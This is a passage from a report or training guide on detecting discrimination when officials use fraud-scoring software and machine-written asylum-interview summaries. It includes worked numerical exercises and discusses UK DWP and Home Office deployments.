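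Drawing people's attention directly to their own decisions has had better results. Dube and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Owens and others in which supervisors asked officers to discuss how they had handled recent incidents. Six weeks later, these officers were less likely to make arrests. Alesina and colleagues cite research on professional basketball referees, whose racial bias disappeared after the media publicised a study that had measured it. The referees had taken no course, but they now knew that somebody was counting their decisions. This suggests that a benefits agency could achieve more with a monthly conversation about a few real suspensions than with an annual lecture on prejudice. But none of these studies compared training with and without monitoring, so the advantage of combining them is only plausible.

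### Counting who gets a phone call

No trial described here taught officials to look for unequal outcomes across files, although this is the skill most directly related to recognising discrimination. The basketball study comes closest, but outside researchers counted the outcomes.

The training would have to teach some statistics. Suppose a caseworker reviews 40 flagged claims, 20 from women and 20 from men, and phones 10 of the women and 14 of the men before deciding whether to suspend their payments. If she treated everyone alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in three, so she cannot tell from her own files whether she favours men. If 20 caseworkers each had the same figures, the office would have phoned 200 of 400 women and 280 of 400 men, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

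Caseworkers need to learn to record whom they phoned and why, and managers or analysts to combine and compare the records. An agency could test such training by giving half its offices, chosen at random, regular figures and a short course on how to read them, then comparing the gaps between groups in who gets phoned across both sets of offices a year later. Staff would also have to learn that a gap is a reason to read the files but does not establish discrimination. For example, an office may have phoned fewer women because more of them had already sent a letter explaining the discrepancy.

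## A training exercise worked through: one benefit claim and one fraud score

Caseworkers can practise checking a single claim and comparing groups of claimants in one half-day exercise. The exercise below uses Leila Haddad's claim for help with her rent, followed by a machine-written summary of an asylum interview. All the figures for the agency handling Haddad's claim are invented, and nobody has tested the exercise with staff.

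### How often a flag is right

Suppose the agency receives 10,000 claims, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. Group B consists of claimants with an immigrant background, including Haddad. In each group, 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent, and the software flags 70 per cent of those. It also flags 5 per cent of honest claims in group A and 12 per cent in group B. The trainer gives trainees only these figures and asks them to work out how many of the flagged claims are fraudulent.

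| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 160 | 40 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 112 | 28 |
| Honest claimants | 7,840 | 1,960 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 392 | 235 |
| All flags | 504 | 263 |
| Share of flags that are right | 22% | 11% |

Most flags are wrong in both groups, because there are 49 honest claimants for every fraudster and even a small error rate among the honest claimants produces many false positives. A caseworker who has heard that the software catches 70 per cent of fraud may wrongly assume that 70 per cent of flags are right.

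The two groups have the same fraud rate, so the agency cannot blame the gap on the conflict between fairness standards that arose in the COMPAS dispute. If its software wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest claimants in group B, as it does in the other group, 22 per cent of flags would be correct in both groups.

The figures are a reason to examine the evidence behind every flag and to get the software repaired. Some trainees will instead conclude that they should take flags on group B less seriously, but a caseworker who cleared group B's claims more readily because of the claimants' background would be treating group A claimants worse because of theirs.

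### What the caseworkers add

The agency suspends payments unless a caseworker clears the flag. Suppose caseworkers never clear a flag on a fraudulent claim. They clear half the false flags in group A but only 30 per cent in group B, perhaps because they phone people like Berg more often than people like Haddad. In group A, 196 honest claimants (2.5 per cent) lose their payments, compared with 165 (8.4 per cent) in group B.

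The software flagged honest people in group B at 2.4 times the rate of honest people in group A. After the caseworkers' review, honest people in group B were about 3.4 times as likely to have their payments suspended. A manager who looked only at the totals would see that staff had reduced 627 false flags to 361 wrongful suspensions, and might conclude that human oversight was working well.

Trainees can then calculate what different remedies would achieve for group B.

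| Remedy | Honest people in group B suspended | Share of honest people in group B | Ratio to group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165 | 8.4% | 3.4 |
| Staff clear half the false flags in both groups | 118 | 6.0% | 2.4 |
| Software wrongly flags 5% in both groups | 69 | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Both | 49 | 2.5% | 1.0 |

With these numbers, a course that made caseworkers perfectly even-handed would spare 47 people in group B, while fixing the software would spare 96. Another agency could find the opposite, so it needs to measure both sources of error before deciding how much to spend on training.

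Measuring them is difficult because the agency's records show whom staff suspended, not who was honest. Staff suspended 61 per cent of flagged claimants in group A (308 of 504) and 73 per cent in group B (193 of 263). An analyst who counted every suspension as confirmed fraud would conclude that the software was more accurate for group B, although it is only half as accurate for that group. If developers retrained the software on those decisions, it would learn the caseworkers' bias too.

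### A real fairness assessment

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to decide which requests for advances, or early payments of the benefit Universal Credit, to check for fraud. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares how often the model refers people from different groups and how often those referrals are correct. It counts a referral as correct if staff then refuse the payment. If one group is referred more often than another and a higher share of its referrals are correct, the department regards this as a sign that the model is working. Haddad's agency would pass this test, because group B is flagged 2.1 times as often and caseworkers are 1.2 times as likely to uphold its flags.

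The department has a safeguard that Haddad's agency lacks. Its reviewers receive no risk score and do not know that the model sent them a request, and they also get randomly chosen requests that the model rated as low risk. This should prevent them from simply deferring to the model, but it does not stop them from judging some claimants more harshly for other reasons.

In the year to March 2025, the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and about the same share of referrals was correct in both groups. Non-UK nationals were therefore more than twice as likely to face a delay on a request that staff later approved. The model was 2.8 times as likely to refer people aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, but referrals of the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. The department decided to retrain the model but saw "minimal concerns of discrimination",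 partly because the median delay for people it went on to pay was one day.

*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, describes the same model as "riddled with algorithmic bias". The department's figures show an unequal burden, but the department published only ratios, so they don't show what share of honest people in each group the model referred. A day's delay is also far less serious than a suspension, although it can matter to someone who has asked for an advance to buy food.

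### One file, step by step

Trainees next receive Haddad's file without the score. She applied in early May and declared €1,050 for each of the previous three months, €600 from a school and €450 from a cleaning company. The tax record shows €600 for February, €1,500 for March and €1,050 for April. The agency starts paying immediately but can suspend payments while it checks.

The caseworker begins with the evidence. She adds up the three months in the tax record and gets €3,150, exactly what Haddad declared. She also reads the letter in which the cleaning company explains that it paid February's wages in March. She records a provisional decision to continue the payments, subject to a call to Haddad. Recording the decision will not fully protect her from the score's influence, as the dot-guessing trial showed, but if she later decides differently, the trainer can see what changed her mind.

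Now she sees the score of 78 and tells the trainer that it measures how closely the claim resembles past fraud cases. The trainer then shows her the three inputs that raised it most: the March discrepancy, having two employers and Haddad's postcode.

The caseworker has already checked the discrepancy, so treating the score as further evidence of fraud would count the same €450 twice. Having two employers makes a reporting mistake more likely, but it is also normal for cleaners, and many cleaners in this city have an immigrant background. The postcode has no bearing on what Haddad earned. Either input may therefore be a proxy. The caseworker cannot decide alone whether the software may lawfully use them, but she can disregard them in this case and note them for a report.

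She should keep asking questions even if a supplier assures her that its model does not use a protected characteristic. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, examined the advances model after complaints about nationality. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that confidential evidence satisfied the IMA that "nationality, or similar" was not a risk factor. The higher referral rate for non-UK nationals must then come from other data items that differ between UK and non-UK nationals. Those items may be good indicators of fraud, but somebody has to check whether they are.

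If the agency does not show the caseworker the inputs to the fraud score, she should record that she does not know why the software selected the claim, and treat the flag only as a reason to open the file.

Next she phones Haddad and asks, "Your tax record shows €1,500 for March. Can you tell me how that happened?" This is better than asking "Why didn't you declare all your income?", which assumes that Haddad left some out. She would ask Berg the same question, and would write to a claimant who could not use the phone. Haddad explains that the cleaning company paid her late in February, which matches the letter.

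The caseworker decides to continue the payments. Where the law gives her a choice, she has to make that choice in this case and cannot just apply the cut-off. If the cleaning company had denied writing the letter, the same steps could have led to an equally good decision to suspend the payments.

Trainees need files of that kind too. In a pack of 20 flagged claims with realistic proportions, three or four would be fraudulent. The software misses 60 frauds among 9,233 unflagged claims, so trainees would have to read about 150 unflagged files to find one. The trainer therefore has to include a higher proportion of missed frauds and should tell trainees so. Otherwise they may go back to work far too suspicious of people without a flag.

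### A poor and a good statement of reasons

A caseworker who followed the score might write this:

> High fraud risk (score 78). Income discrepancy identified for March. Evidence insufficient. Payments suspended.

Without the score, the only fact left in the statement is that a discrepancy exists. The agency could send the same wording to hundreds of people. It does not give the size of the discrepancy, mention the letter or explain what evidence would be enough, so Haddad cannot correct a mistake in it.

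The caseworker who followed the steps could write:

> Ms Haddad declared €1,050 for March, but the tax record shows €1,500. The extra €450 is one month's pay from her cleaning job. Her employer wrote that it paid her February wages in March, and Ms Haddad gave the same explanation by phone on 12 May. The tax record supports this, because February is €450 lower than usual and April is normal. Her income over the three months matches her declaration, so her payments continue. Fraud software selected this claim for review. I gave its score no weight because I have checked the March difference, and her postcode and number of employers are not evidence of fraud.

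The trainer can ask someone to cover the last two sentences and check whether the rest still supports the decision. Under the ICO's standard, the people affected, especially the most vulnerable, should be able to assess the reasons for themselves. Haddad could show this statement to her employer and ask whether each sentence was true.

An official may decide from the score and then look for facts to justify the result, so the reasons given can be good even when the process was bad. The trainer should therefore compare the statement with the provisional decision.

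### From one file to a pattern

Suppose the caseworker has established that Haddad's flag was wrong. With the agency's software, 89 per cent of flags in group B are wrong, and 78 per cent would still be wrong with a repaired version. A flag in group B is therefore only about 1.15 times as likely to be wrong with the biased software as with the repaired one, so a single file provides almost no evidence of bias.

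To find a pattern, the agency has to record for each claim whether the software flagged it, whether staff contacted the claimant, what they decided before and after seeing the score, and whether anyone later corrected the decision. Analysts also need each claimant's group, but caseworkers do not have to see it. An independent reviewer has to examine random samples of both flagged and unflagged claims, because without the unflagged ones the agency cannot tell how much fraud the software misses in each group.

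Fairly small samples can reveal gaps as large as these, but smaller gaps need much larger samples. With about 250 honest claimants from each group, the agency would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between false-flag rates of 5 and 12 per cent. To detect that staff clear 50 per cent of false flags in one group and 30 per cent in the other, it would need just over 90 false flags from each. A reviewer would have to examine about 225 flagged files to find that many.

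Group data are often missing. Fewer than 70 per cent of the people the British advances model referred had given usable answers to the DWP's optional equality questions, so the department measured only one protected characteristic, age. It analysed nationality separately and said it was not protected, although the Equality Act defines race to include nationality. An internal analysis from February 2024 had treated nationality as protected. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, that analysis found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it covered, including disability and marital status.

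Agencies that buy software should agree on access to such data with the supplier before they sign a contract. The EHRC recommends that the contract require the supplier to provide any information the authority needs for monitoring.

### Reporting a concern and pausing the software

The caseworker can report a concern without first proving discrimination. She could write: "Since March I have reviewed 14 flagged claims from tenants with two employers. In 12 of them, a late wage payment explained the difference. Most of these tenants live in the same two postcodes. Please compare flags on people with one employer and people with two." She sends this to a named person who can obtain the figures and must answer by a fixed date.

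The agency should decide in advance how large a gap will start an investigation. The British department calls a ratio between groups "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25. A rule like this stops managers from explaining away each new result, but the ratio alone can neither establish nor rule out discrimination. In Haddad's agency, the share of flags that staff upheld differed between groups by a ratio of only 1.2, so managers who relied on this range would have missed the worst problem.

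If the concern looks serious, a manager can start by ordering that payments continue until someone has examined the evidence behind each flag. If that is not enough, the manager can switch off the flags and have staff check claims at random. Staff would find about 15 frauds among 767 randomly chosen claims, compared with 140 among the 767 flagged ones. The agency would detect about 125 fewer frauds for every 10,000 claims, but honest people would no longer lose their rent money because of a wrong flag. Managers who have practised this choice will find it easier to make quickly.

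Switching off the software does not help the 361 people whose benefits the agency has already wrongly suspended. The trainer should ask managers who would find these people, who would repay them, and how the agency would know which suspensions to reopen. In the EU, the agency may also have to inform the supplier and the supervisory authority.

### A summary that leaves out a fact

Trainees can use the same method on a machine-written summary, but a summary has no score or flag to show them where to look. Britain's Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on two eight-week pilots in 2024. Decision-makers with summaries took on average 23 minutes (32 per cent) less to review a transcript. A check on a sample of decisions found similar quality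 with and without the tool.

The pilots could not show whether decision-makers would notice a bad summary, because specialists first read every summary and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The evidence about over-reliance came from 11 interviews, in which nobody felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, but the Joint Research Centre's experiment showed that people often cannot tell when they have been influenced. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, so anyone checking a sentence had to search for its source. The pilots also had too few cases to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups.

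All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists later checked 203 summaries. Of these, 22 per cent failed a first assessment, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second stage failed there. The Home Office has not made clear what counts as a failure, so these results cannot be compared directly with the pilot's 9 per cent. The sample covered about 0.3 per cent of an estimated 70,000 cases.

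theslowai writes in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that an inbox where caseworkers can report bad summaries received seven reports in four months. If 9 per cent of 70,000 summaries were faulty, caseworkers would have had about 6,300 to report. An agency cannot rely on voluntary reports to find such errors.

The Home Office's main safeguard is that decision-makers must read all the evidence. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, confirms this requirement. The rule is right, but decision-makers need time to follow it. In a 2025 survey for the borders inspectorate's *An inspection of asylum casework*, 84 per cent of 252 decision-makers said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output. Someone behind on a target can easily read the summary instead of the transcript.

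In this exercise, an invented applicant, Yonas Tekle, tells his interviewer that he attended two demonstrations and has never been in prison. On page 31 of the transcript, he adds that police came to his mother's house looking for him after he left the country. The summary reads: "The applicant attended two demonstrations. He was not imprisoned. He left the country in May." Every sentence is true, but the summary omits the best evidence that the authorities are interested in him.

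A trainee who checks each sentence of the summary against the transcript will find no error. To find what the summary leaves out, she also has to read the transcript before opening the summary and list the facts on which the claim depends, with page numbers. She then checks whether the summary contains each fact and finds that it omits the police visit.

A poor statement of reasons would read, "The applicant has not shown that the authorities have any interest in him." A better one begins with his evidence: "On page 31 the applicant described a police visit to his mother's home after he left." The official then says whether she believes this and why. She cites the transcript, never the summary, so that a colleague or judge can check her reasoning. The Home Office could build such exercises from the summaries its specialists rejected in the pilots, since it already knows what is wrong with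 them.

One omission, like one wrong flag, does not show that a tool treats a group unfairly. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, argues that summaries are more likely to be wrong or partial when the person's first language is not English. To test this, the Home Office would have to record the language of each interview and compare how often summaries in each language group omit an important fact.

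It could also ask Tekle. If he could read the summary in his own language before the decision, he would probably notice at once that the police visit was missing. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that the Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses AI to summarise their cases. According to a legal opinion the group commissioned, denying applicants the chance to correct an inaccurate summary could breach data protection law.
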